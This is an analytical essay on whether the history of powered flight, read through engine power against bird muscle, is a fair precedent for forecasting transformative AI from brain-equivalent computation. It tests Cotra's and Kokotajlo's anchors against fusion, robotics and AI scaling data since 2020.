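Cotra's evolution anchor also starts from evolution, using an estimate of about 10^41 FLOP for its total computation. The editorial multiplies the time evolution took by a thousand, whereas Cotra mainly uses evolution's computation as an upper limit. If the editorial had also treated evolution's time as an upper limit, it would have predicted flight within ten thousand years. That prediction would have been correct, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to fund Langley.

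The writer justified the factor of a thousand by saying that a bird wants to fly and keeps trying until it can, while a machine is passive matter. The writer was wrong about evolution, since a bird's efforts don't reshape its descendants' wings. The writer also overlooked the machine's builders, who keep trying and can apply what they learn to the next machine.

A more accurate figure for how long birds took to evolve flight would have made the forecast worse. Birds took millions of years to evolve from ancestors that couldn't fly, and replacing ten thousand years with ten million in the same calculation gives a wait of ten billion years. Measuring nature more carefully improves a forecast only if the quantity measured is relevant to what engineers must do, and the time evolution took has almost no relevance. The case for using computation is better because developers can buy more of it each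 year and use it to search, which they can't do with time.

In the same editorial, the writer assumed that Langley's equations were right and that the trouble lay in building the machine accurately enough to match them. This was a reasonable diagnosis, given the twisted propeller shafts and the wing structure that later collapsed.

### Forecasts from engine power

Chanute recalled in September 1901 that anyone who looked into flight used to conclude very soon that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. He was introducing Wilbur Wright to a meeting of engineers in Chicago, and his introduction appears with the text of Wright's lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901).

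Comparing engines with birds had already wrongly suggested that powered flight was near. Around 1868, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* described a steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and produced slightly more than one horsepower. The article treated this as apparent proof that engines could be light enough for flight, and noted that a wild goose often weighs more than the whole machine. If the reported figures are right, the engine delivered about 126 W/kg, more than the sustained output of bird muscle, about 35 years before the first powered flight.

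There are good reasons to doubt the figure. The horsepower was calculated from piston area, steam pressure and piston speed, assuming full pressure throughout the stroke and no friction, and the weight seems to leave out water and fuel. An engineer who measured the power with a brake and a stopwatch might have got a much smaller number. Still, someone watching for muscle parity in 1868 could have announced it in good faith.

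Chanute compared the weight per horsepower of bird muscle and engines. He put bird muscle at 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight, or about 82 W/kg, and at 5 or 6 pounds in short bursts, or roughly 270 to 330 W/kg. Both figures are close to modern measurements. In 1890 the lightest steam engines he could find in use weighed 60 pounds per horsepower with their boilers, three times his figure for muscle in ordinary flight. Gas engines weighed 88 pounds and electric motors 130. He wrote that rivalling a bird had seemed hopeless, but by 1894 Hargrave and Maxim had reduced the weight of their engines to about 10.7 and 8 pounds per horsepower, respectively.

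Langley based his argument on measurements of power rather than on birds. In *Experiments in Aerodynamics* (1891), he reported three years of tests in which a steam engine swung flat plates through the air on a long rotating arm. He concluded that existing engines had enough power to hold a heavy body in the air. One horsepower could support more than 200 pounds at about 45 miles per hour, and builders had recently made steam engines that weighed less than 10 pounds per horsepower. He may have been counting engines without boilers, since Chanute had just found nothing in use that weighed less than 60 pounds per horsepower.

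Langley's figure of 200 pounds was far too optimistic. In the power formula, it requires propeller efficiency times lift-to-drag ratio to be about 24, but the product was about 5 for the Flyer and only about 20 even for the *Gossamer Albatross*. He had tested bare plates, with no frame or propeller, and had treated air friction on their surfaces as negligible. But his conclusion had a lot of room for error. If 10 pounds of engine can hold up 200 pounds, the engine is only 5% of the total weight. With performance five times worse, it would be 25%, almost exactly the engine's share of the Flyer's weight.

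Chanute corrected for much of this. He allowed 100 pounds per horsepower for a complete aeroplane and guessed that the motor could make up half the weight:

100 × 1/2 = 50 pounds of motor per horsepower

The same calculation for the Flyer gives about 62 × 0.24, or 15 pounds, so the figure of 50 was still more than three times too high. Chanute seems to have known that it might be, and he concluded more cautiously that flight might be possible with motors of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' engine weighed between about 12 and 15 pounds per horsepower, so Chanute had given the right range nine years early. He based it mostly on experiments with models and plates, and used the bird as a benchmark for the motor.

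But he added the condition that people also solve the remaining problems. He listed ten problems, including materials, take-off and landing. The motor had been the hardest, but he now thought balance was. Almost every failure he had reviewed came from a lack of balance, and he compared the bird to an acrobat who balances by instinct. Langley came to a similar view. *The Langley Aerodrome* takes the constant rocking of soaring gulls and buzzards as a sign that a machine would need something more than mechanical power, though it wasn't clear what. After his 1891 book, Langley took five years to get even an unmanned model to fly properly. *Samuel Pierpoint Langley* attributes much of the difficulty to launching it at the correct angle.

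Wilbur Wright agreed about the engine but was much more pessimistic about the date. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years after that remark, and he said the experience had made him distrust all predictions, including his own.

This is a memory from seven years later, and it may have been shaped to make a good story for a speech. It does fit the summer of 1901, when the new glider had done so badly. Yet within weeks Wilbur told the Chicago engineers that balance and steering were the one real difficulty left. Once that was solved, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He knew which problem remained and was working on it himself, but he still seems to have overestimated the time needed by a factor of 25.

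Yudkowsky applies this point to new technology in general. He writes that some people said two years before the first flight that it was 50 years away, while others said decades too early that it was about to happen. He names nobody, but Wilbur Wright fits the first description and Scientific American comes close to the second.

### Choosing the threshold in 1890

A forecaster who wanted to learn from birds around 1890 had several comparisons to choose from, and they gave wildly different answers.

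| Comparison with birds | Figure used | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest flying animal | About 50 pounds | Nobody will ever fly a machine with a person aboard |
| Wing area and weight of an enlarged bird | Area × 4, weight × 8 | Only tiny machines, without a new material |
| Time evolution took | 1,000 to 10,000 years | A wait of 1 to 10 million years |
| Power that muscle sustains | 20 pounds per horsepower | Light enough engines by about 1894 |
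| Power of muscle in bursts | 5 or 6 pounds per horsepower | Light enough engines between 1894 and 1902 |

Kokotajlo chose to compare engines and muscle by power-to-weight ratio before he saw any data, so the match is some evidence that the ratio mattered to flight. If the ratio had nothing to do with flight, and engines were equally likely to match muscle at any time between 1800 and 1950, the chance of their doing so within ten years of 1903 would be about one in seven.

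But he knew that aeroplanes had worked, so he could ignore the first three rows of the table. LeConte had defended the first in 1888. Newcomb and the New York Times used the other two against flying machines only after 1900, but a forecaster in 1890 could have thought of them too. Someone who gave all five rows equal weight would have put most of the probability on never or the very distant future.

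This advantage is fairly small, because people made the same choice without it. Chanute compared engines with bird muscle years before the first flight, and he describes the motor as the problem others had considered most important. They could also check their reason for the choice, because the calculation of what keeps a machine up includes power for weight, as Langley's and Chanute's sums show, and doesn't include the age of the bird lineage. A well-informed forecaster in 1890 could therefore have picked muscle parity, with good grounds for preferring it to LeConte's limit.

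Hindsight helps more with the problems that came after the engine. Kokotajlo knows that balance took about a decade to solve once engines were light enough, so it looks to him like a detail. Chanute and Wilbur Wright understood balance better than almost anyone else at the time, but they couldn't know how soon it would be solved.

The forecaster would also have had trouble predicting when engines would match birds. By Chanute's account, the lightest steam engines weighed 60 pounds per horsepower in about 1886, and the lightest he found in 1890 weighed the same. Extending that flat trend would never have reached parity, at 20 pounds per horsepower. By 1894 the best engines weighed around 10, largely because Hargrave and Maxim had built engines for flight.

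## Is flight a fair precedent for intelligence?

Choosing the right comparison in 1890 would have told a forecaster something about aeroplanes. It helps with AI only if AI resembles flight. Written out as premises, the argument from flight is:

1. Powered flight became feasible at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram.
2. Intelligence resembles flight in the respects that made this happen.
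3. So transformative AI should become feasible at about the time developers can match the brain's computation.

The first premise is fairly well supported, since engines matched the sustained power of muscle about ten years before the Wrights flew. The second has much weaker support. Kokotajlo defends it mainly with the dialogue between Shorty and Longs, which shows that the objections to the two inventions are similar, but the inventions themselves could still be very different.

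### No equation for the requirement

An engineer can calculate the power an aircraft needs from its weight, speed and drag, but nobody can calculate the FLOP needed to do a job, such as running a company, from a description of the job.

Langley's calculations were badly wrong, but they used roughly the right quantities, so better measurements could correct them. For intelligence, researchers haven't agreed on which quantities to measure.

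Kokotajlo sketched a reply to a reader, suggesting that what we know about neural networks partly fills the gap. A big enough network can represent practically any relation between inputs and outputs, so with enough data it should be able to learn any human skill. He thinks "big enough" probably means about the size of a human brain. But the mathematics showing that networks can represent these relations doesn't specify how big they must be or guarantee that training will find the right parameters. Only the claim about size relies on the brain, and that is the claim the analogy with flight was meant to support.

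Animal brains also give some reason to doubt that size is the key variable in intelligence. An African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a person. The elephant is not a decisive counterexample, because most of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. But discounting those neurons requires a theory of which neurons matter for intelligence.

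At the other extreme, *Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024) describes a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its 7,400 or so neurons before it becomes an adult. With fewer than 400 left, it can still fly and find hosts for its young. A honeybee has about a million neurons, some 2,500 times as many. The bee does a great deal that the wasp doesn't, but an engineer who studied bees to estimate the computing needed to fly and find a target would have badly overestimated it. Burden, an engineer who works on legged robots, concludes that robots could do far more with far less computing power if they had the right bodies and their builders knew how to use those bodies.

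### Flight evolved four times

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that the comparison with flight therefore makes intelligence look easier than it is.

This is fairly weak evidence. The number of times a trait evolves depends on how complicated it is, but also on how often it is useful and whether small steps lead to it. No animal has evolved wheels, for example, though people find them easy to make. Apes, crows and octopuses are good at solving problems, and their common ancestors probably weren't, so much of the way to human intelligence may be easier to evolve than the count of one suggests. Only a species with human-level intelligence can do the counting, so it will always find at least one case, however unlikely that intelligence was to evolve.

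That last point matters more for the evolution anchor than for the lifetime anchor, because the lifetime anchor assumes that developers already have a design that can learn as a child does. Suppose that only one in a thousand planets like the early Earth ever produces human-level intelligence. Rerunning evolution from the start would then take about a thousand attempts on average, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^44.

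### Doing the jobs of birds

People could watch a machine and see whether it flew. "Intelligence" may mean one skill or all of them, so it is less clear what a forecast of AI predicts.

Some people have tried to make flight equally unclear. In an online argument in 2011, one participant held that engineers had never achieved flight in general, only "expert flight systems". When his opponent pointed out that aeroplanes are faster than birds and better at carrying freight, he replied that a harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, and that a Boeing 747 freighter can take off at almost twice its empty weight. By those figures the freighter does better than the eagle, since it carries nearly its own empty weight in fuel and cargo. He also pointed out, more soundly, that an eagle can snatch prey off a mountainside or out of the water, which no aeroplane can do.

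A satire from 2022 takes this reasoning further, arguing that birds' jobs are safe because no aeroplane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest as a cuckoo chick does. It mocks people who dismiss AI because it still fails at something humans can do. The satire works because aeroplanes changed war and travel without doing most of what birds do.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so the same answer works for it. But that answer also makes the brain a weaker guide to how much computation AI needs. If a machine can transform the world while lacking much of what a brain does, it may need much less computation than a brain, or much more if it does things no brain can. Aeroplane designers didn't have this problem because even an aeroplane with one narrow job has to stay up, and staying up takes most of the power. Nobody has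 found a part of thinking that every useful AI must do and that accounts for most of the brain's computation.

### Running, training and searching

Muscle parity compares the power of a working engine with that of a working muscle. The closest equivalent for AI compares a computer's speed with a brain's, and supercomputers had matched the brain's speed well before 2020.

The lifetime anchor instead adds up 32 years of learning. Flight has no real counterpart to this, since the Wrights learned to fly on gliders, without an engine. There are good reasons to count training, which is where AI developers need the most computation, but those reasons come from machine learning rather than from flight. The history of engines supports Moravec's comparison of running speeds better than it supports the lifetime anchor.

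A defender could answer that the first computer as fast as a brain was, like Maxim's steam plant, far too expensive for most people to experiment with. This is reasonable, but it makes affordability part of the threshold, so a forecaster also has to specify how cheap such a computer must be.

Developers can also use computation to search for better designs. Kokotajlo sees this as an advantage for AI over aircraft, because a developer can test an AI design on the computer that will run it, whereas an aircraft designer has to build something to test. With 10^27 FLOP, a developer could train a thousand different networks for the equivalent of a human lifetime each.

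A reader objected that searching for a design and training it draw on the same supply of computation. Suppose a developer has 10^24 FLOP, one lifetime's worth, and needs to try a billion designs. Each design then gets 10^15 FLOP, or one second of brain activity. If finding the missing ideas takes an automated search on that scale, they will come long after developers have enough computation to reach the lifetime anchor. Kokotajlo expects people to remain involved, which would make the search much shorter, but then progress depends partly on how quickly people have ideas.

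### Fusion

Even if AI closely resembled flight, flight might be an unusual case. One of Kokotajlo's readers tested this by rewriting the dialogue to be about fusion power, which would generate energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In the new version, Shorty says that the key variables are temperature and pressure. Shorty calls controlling the plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens, a detail that stronger magnets will solve.

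The Sun's core is at over 15 million kelvins, according to EBSCO's *Solar interior*. Tokamaks, machines that hold plasma in a ring with magnets, reached about 3.5 million kelvins in 1969 (T-3) and about 18 million in 1976 (PLT), according to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025). But no controlled experiment released more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel until December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California got 1.5 times as much energy out of a fuel capsule as its lasers had delivered. That was 46 years after PLT passed the temperature of the Sun's core, compared with a delay of about ten years for flight.

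Even that success is narrow. The facility had raised its ratio to 4.13 by April 2025, but that ratio excludes most of the electricity the lasers use. In August 2026 it was still the only machine to have passed break-even, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post for a company that expects its own tokamak to be next. Investors have put $14.2 billion into the industry since 2021, but *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) describes the technology as still unproven at commercial scale.

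Kokotajlo at first agreed that control looked like a key variable for fusion. Another reader then pointed out that the Sun is a poor standard, because it produces very little power for its size and is bright only because it is enormous. A cubic metre of its core gives off 250 to 300 watts, according to ITER, the international fusion project, which is about the same as a cubic metre of manure. A power station would need about 3.6 million cubic metres of such material to produce a gigawatt of heat, more than the volume of the Great Pyramid. A useful reactor has to do much better than the Sun, so matching the Sun's temperature is not the threshold for useful fusion power. Kokotajlo accepted this and stopped treating fusion as a counterexample.

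He probably conceded too much. The reader's explanation is right, but it explains how a measurement of nature misled Shorty. A forecaster who looked only at the Sun's temperature would have been decades early and would have needed a theory of reactors to see why. The choice of variable also matters here. PLT's plasma was hotter than the Sun's core but about a trillion times less dense, so a forecaster who had chosen density would have been far from announcing parity in 1976.

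In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot the plasma in a useful fusion reactor must be, and the minimum value of its density multiplied by the time it holds its heat. Fusion experiments didn't pass break-even until 67 years later. So even an equation for what is required, which AI forecasters lack, isn't enough to predict when someone will achieve it.

The theory does show which shortfalls can be offset. According to Wurzel and Hsu, a reactor can work with a thinner plasma if it holds heat for longer, or the reverse, but neither density nor time can make up for too low a temperature. The MagLIF device reached a high enough product of density, time and temperature to break even by the usual standard for magnetic machines. It still fell far short of breaking even, because that standard assumes a plasma at over 200 million kelvins and MagLIF's was at about 30 million. Nobody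 knows whether extra computation can make up for all the ideas that AI still lacks, as a longer time can make up for low density, or whether it can't replace some of them, just as a longer time can't replace temperature.

### Robots that run

Legged robots are a better parallel, because engineers have compared them with animals part by part. In *Science Robotics* in 2024, Burden and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on power, frame, actuation (the motors or muscles), sensing and control. With few exceptions, the engineered parts were as good as the animal ones or better, according to the abstract quoted in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*. CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet)* (2024) reports that a good lithium-ion battery can deliver up to 10 kilowatts per kilogram, about ten times as much as animal tissue.

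Yet animals were still much better at running. According to Burden, this was because engineers didn't know how to put the parts together, and because the usual measurements of parts don't predict how well the whole robot runs. The one clear exception is an animal's metabolism, which would take a runner about ten times as far as petrol of the same weight and nearly a hundred times as far as batteries. But this matters only if the robot can't stop to refuel.

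Robots have become much faster since then. The winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for robots, in 2025, took 2 hours and 40 minutes. AP's *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that the winner in April 2026 took 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is about 57 minutes. In August 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58.

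The sprinter then hit a padded barrier and fell over. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), the engineer Dennis Hong says the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that roboticists similarly think running fast on a known course is far easier than folding laundry.

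Both sides can use this case. Half-marathon times fell by a factor of three in a year, and batteries and motors can't have improved nearly as much. This looks like Shorty's prediction that the details get worked out quickly once the hardware is good enough. But the hardware had already been good enough for some time, and nobody could have predicted the 2026 improvement just from knowing that the hardware matched muscle. There doesn't seem to be a chart of when robot motors and batteries first did so, so the delay could be five years or thirty.

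### Cameras, leaves and artificial muscle

Other machines have received even less scrutiny as precedents. Photography was useful in the nineteenth century, but Christiano estimated that a camera sensor from 2003 was still thousands of times worse than the eye for the power it used. A forecaster who expected photography to become useful only once it matched the eye on this measure would have been wrong by well over a century.

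Solar panels are harder to classify. The first practical silicon cell, in 1954, turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity, while crops typically store about 1% of it. By this measure, practical silicon cells matched plants from the start. But solar electricity was too expensive for general use until the 2010s, so price determined when it mattered to most people.

Artificial muscles are materials that contract in response to heat or voltage. Since about 2014, some coiled nylon fibres have produced far more power per kilogram than animal muscle, but they waste nearly all the energy they take in, and most robots still use electric motors.

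| Machine and counterpart | What to compare | Parity with nature | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane and bird | Sustained power per kg | Early 1890s | 1903 |
| Fusion reactor and Sun | Temperature | 1976 | 2022 for break-even; no power station yet |
| Legged robot and animal | Power per kg | Before 2024; nobody seems to have dated it | 2026 for sprinting; not yet for general use |
| Camera and eye | Performance for the power used | After 2003, if at all | Nineteenth century |
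| Solar panel and leaf | Share of sunlight captured | 1954 or earlier | 1954 for a practical cell; 2010s for cheap power |
| Artificial muscle and muscle | Power per kg | By about 2014 | Not yet in most robots |

Flight is the clearest case of success soon after parity, and the solar cell also fits if a working device counts as success. The list is short and informal, and someone else could reasonably choose other inputs or dates. It gives little reason to think that flight is typical.

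One of Kokotajlo's readers added a case with no obvious input to measure. Living cells prove that tiny machines can copy themselves. But even if a factory could place every atom in a cubic millimetre of material, its owners wouldn't know what to build. The reader argued that if extra brute force can generally replace understanding, it should do so here too.

Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't relying on a general rule. His reasons are specific to AI, namely that bigger networks work better and that developers can test designs by computer. This is a sensible position, but the aeroplane adds little support to it, because those reasons would be just as good if the first aeroplane had flown in 1850 or 1950.

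### How far one precedent should move a forecaster

A small calculation shows how much flight could be worth as evidence. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose a forecaster considers two possibilities. Either there is a real pattern, in which technologies with a natural counterpart succeed near parity 70% of the time, or there is no pattern and they do so 20% of the time by coincidence. The forecaster gives the pattern a 20% chance of being real. Before looking at any cases, the chance that AI arrives near parity is

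0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

The forecaster then learns that flight came near parity. This is 3.5 times as likely if the pattern is real (0.7 / 0.2), so the odds on the pattern rise from 1 to 4 to 3.5 to 4, which is a probability of 47%. The chance for AI becomes

0.47 × 0.7 + 0.53 × 0.2 = 0.43

But this assumes AI is certainly the same kind of case as flight. If the forecaster thinks there is only an even chance of that, and would otherwise stay at 30%, their estimate should be about 37%.

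Now suppose that somebody went through five technologies and told the forecaster only about one that fitted. If the pattern is real, the chance of finding at least one fit among the five is 1 − 0.3^5, or more than 99%. If there is no pattern, the chance is still 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The evidence now favours the pattern by a factor of only about 1.5.

| What the forecaster learns | Chance the pattern is real | Chance AI arrives near parity | The same, if AI has an even chance of being a similar case |
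|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Flight fits, and nobody chose it for fitting | 47% | 43% | 37% |
| Flight fits, and somebody chose it from five cases because it did | 27% | 34% | 32% |
| Flight fits and the other four cases don't | 2% | 21% | 25% |

Kokotajlo's use of flight belongs somewhere between the second and third rows. He chose it before he saw any data on engines, so he didn't search for a case that fitted. But writers in general are more likely to choose a famous success than a technology that disappointed people for decades after parity.

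He also has an argument for the lifetime anchor that doesn't use flight. If the evolution anchor is almost certainly enough, spreading the probability evenly over the 17 factors of ten between the two anchors gives each factor about 6%. By his reckoning, that was about four times as much as Cotra gave the lifetime milestone. An even spread is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the result depends on where the range starts and stops and on measuring it in factors of ten.

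Studying other technologies would help more than studying 1903 further. If the forecaster chose a second technology before checking its dates, and it also succeeded near parity, the chance that the pattern is real would rise from 47% to 75%. If AI is the same kind of case, the chance for AI would rise from 43% to 58%. Legged robots would be a good candidate, since the missing dates are probably in old motor and battery catalogues.

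## Testing the flight arguments against AI progress since 2020

AI's record since 2020 tests the precedent more directly than old motor catalogues do. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both wrote in 2021, and the two readings of the history of flight imply different things about the years since. If engine power decided the date of flight and computation plays the same role in AI, capable AI should follow within a few years of training runs passing the lifetime anchor, and the properties of brains that AI lacked in 2021 should prove unnecessary or easy to add. If knowledge decided the date, making the models of 2020 bigger should soon stop helping.

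### When training passed one human lifetime

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, a tenth of the lifetime anchor. Since then, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would have come about 17 months after GPT-3, in late 2021. Google's PaLM had certainly passed the mark by April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

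6 × (5.4 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Leading models have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training since at least March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3 as the first known model above 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to about 500 human lifetimes of brain computation.

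| Training FLOP | Human lifetimes | When runs reached it | What the best models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.1 | By 2020 | Write fluent paragraphs, but often fail at simple arithmetic |
| 10^24 | 1 | Late 2021 or early 2022 | Explain jokes and solve over half of a set of primary-school maths problems |
| 10^25 | 10 | By March 2023 | Pass professional exams and write short programs |
| 10^26 | 100 | February 2025 | Complete some software tasks that take a person about an hour |

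By February 2026, AI models could do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing number of those that take hours, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Whether this bears out Shorty's prediction depends on what counts as success. The first aeroplane flew for less than a minute at a time and was not useful for transport. If the AI equivalent is the first machine that did general intellectual work, even unreliably, then GPT-4 qualifies. It came within about a year and a half of the lifetime mark, a smaller gap than in flight, where the first aeroplane came about ten years after muscle parity.

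But Kokotajlo was writing about transformative AI, which had not arrived by December 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks. But in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that it gave Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models some of its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. One organisation's tasks are a narrow test, and "a few years" may not have passed yet. If AI took as long after parity as flight did, transformative AI would be due by around 2032.

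The starting date is also uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, puts one lifetime of brain computation between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. AlphaStar had passed the low figure by 2019, but no known training run passed the high one until Grok-3 in February 2025. Someone who prefers the high figure could therefore consider transformative AI on schedule if it arrived in 2028.

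Developers also may not have trained a network as large as a brain, which was half of Kokotajlo's milestone. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. The brain has roughly 10^15 synapses, about two thousand times as many. If Nesov is right, these models passed the lifetime anchor because developers trained a fairly small network on far more material than any person encounters. Longs could reasonably say the milestone is still ahead.

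AI capabilities don't seem to have jumped at 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 was already useful at a tenth of the lifetime anchor, and its successors improved gradually. A milestone of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP would have fit this progress about as well. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that the brain's computation marks a threshold.

### Learning from less data

Kokotajlo gave data efficiency as an example of a property that sceptics might think AI needs. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly what a person would read in a hundred lifetimes. Nesov guesses that Opus 4 models were trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all, which would be about 9,000 lifetimes of reading.

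These totals overstate how much data the models need. Developers often train a smaller network on more text because a smaller network takes less computing to run. A direct test would give a model and a person the same material and compare what they learned. Still, the totals show that AI improved enormously as developers trained it on much more data, without first having to make it learn as efficiently as a person.

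Reasoning training can use experience even less efficiently. In this method, a model writes out its working before it answers, and the training rewards approaches that lead to correct answers. The model may write thousands of words and receive feedback only on whether its answer was right. Developers can tolerate this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts cheaply.

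So far this supports Kokotajlo's suspicion that AI could succeed without matching human data efficiency, at least on tasks with plenty of data. But the better argument Kokotajlo constructed for the sceptics was about jobs like running a company, where experience is scarce. Current models can partly make up for this scarcity by learning a new task from a few examples in their instructions, without changing their parameters. But they lose what they learn this way when the conversation ends, unless someone saves notes for them. An employee keeps learning for months, and this difference may partly explain why the models fell short of Epoch's standard.

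Training data could also become scarce. According to one projection, a model sized for the hardware of 2028 would ideally be trained on about 4.5 times as much data as is available. Data efficiency would then matter even for tasks where developers have not needed it so far.

### Whether the GPT design levelled off

In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky made a fairly specific prediction, though he said he only "mostly" suspected it. If the exact GPT architecture were enlarged to the size of Cotra's brain-sized network and trained with existing methods, he expected its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to level off not very far below GPT-3's. He thought the result might behave as GPT-4 would, but not much better. GPT-4 didn't exist yet, so he was guessing at what a modest successor to GPT-3 would be like.

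Anthropic and OpenAI have since published loss curves for their models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that both curves fall over time. OpenAI's starts with GPT-3.5 and continues past GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased model. Anthropic's ends with three unreleased models, and the latest, from November 2026, brought another large fall in loss, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

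Both companies measured loss before the reinforcement-learning stage, which includes reasoning training, so that stage can't explain the improvement. Large language models did not level off near GPT-3, so a reader who took Yudkowsky to be predicting a limit for the whole approach would have been badly misled.

His literal prediction is harder to judge because the curves plot loss against time rather than computation, and developers changed their data and methods along the way. One change was the mixture of experts, a network divided into parts, only a few of which process each token. Developers can therefore enlarge the network without a matching rise in computation. In 2021 Yudkowsky used this technique as an example of how a modest advance could upset Cotra's estimate. He said he didn't expect the technique to succeed, but it has since become common.

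Yudkowsky wrote that even a small change within deep learning would spoil Cotra's calculation if it lowered costs by more than half over two years. Algorithms have since improved about threefold a year, or ninefold over two years. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about the GPT family, but he was right that better methods would make Cotra's calculation out of date.

### What came from scale and what came from new methods

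According to Astral Codex Ten, each year from 2020 to 2025 developers used about 3.6 times as much computation in their largest runs and made each FLOP about three times as useful. Over five years, this comes to about 600 times as much computation and a 240-fold improvement in methods. These figures suggest that computation provided a little over half of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

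This division is less certain than it looks because researchers estimate progress in methods by comparing models that also differ in size. If the developers with the best methods also do the largest training runs, researchers will wrongly attribute some of the gains from methods to size. If those developers do smaller runs, researchers will attribute too much to methods.

Grok 4 suggests that building a larger model doesn't put a developer clearly ahead if it lacks the best methods. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements its rivals had made.

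According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it had turned to reasoning training and other work after the initial training. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, so these models took less computation than Grok-3 had the year before. The largest Claude models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov considers about 3 × 10^26 FLOP plausible for the original Claude Fable 5.

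This looks like the effect of better methods, which can reduce the computation needed for training just as better wings let an aeroplane fly on a weaker engine. Finding those methods also takes computation, which figures for the final training run leave out. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and puts OpenAI's spending on computation for research at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Computation was helping researchers learn how to build better models, much as Shulman and Xu had argued. The Wrights' wind tunnel similarly helped them learn how to build better aircraft, but a better engine would not have improved the tunnel, whereas AI researchers run their experiments on the same chips that train their models.

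### What Cotra's forecast got right and wrong

In his February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that Cotra's framework held up much better than her median of 2052. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, and progress was smooth enough to measure in effective FLOP. Her big mistake was her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve.

The image-recognition study she relied on found that the computation needed to match a program from 2012 halved every 16 months. Even without her downward adjustment, that is only about a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Alexander explains that methods improve faster on the hardest tasks AI can do than on an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the simple improvements.

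The effect on the forecast is large. If effective compute starts at GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020 and grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches Cotra's anchors in roughly these years:

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after Cotra's adjustment | 10^28 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2031 |
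| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2038 |

The later dates are probably too early, because spending can't keep growing this fast for another decade. But the table shows why the growth rate mattered more than the choice among the middle anchors. Alexander reports a similar result from John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030.

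Alexander is impressed that correcting the growth rates gives a date so close to what people now expect. But both dates are forecasts, and nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive. We can check Cotra's growth rates against the record since 2020, but checking her anchors would require knowing how much computation the first transformative system took.

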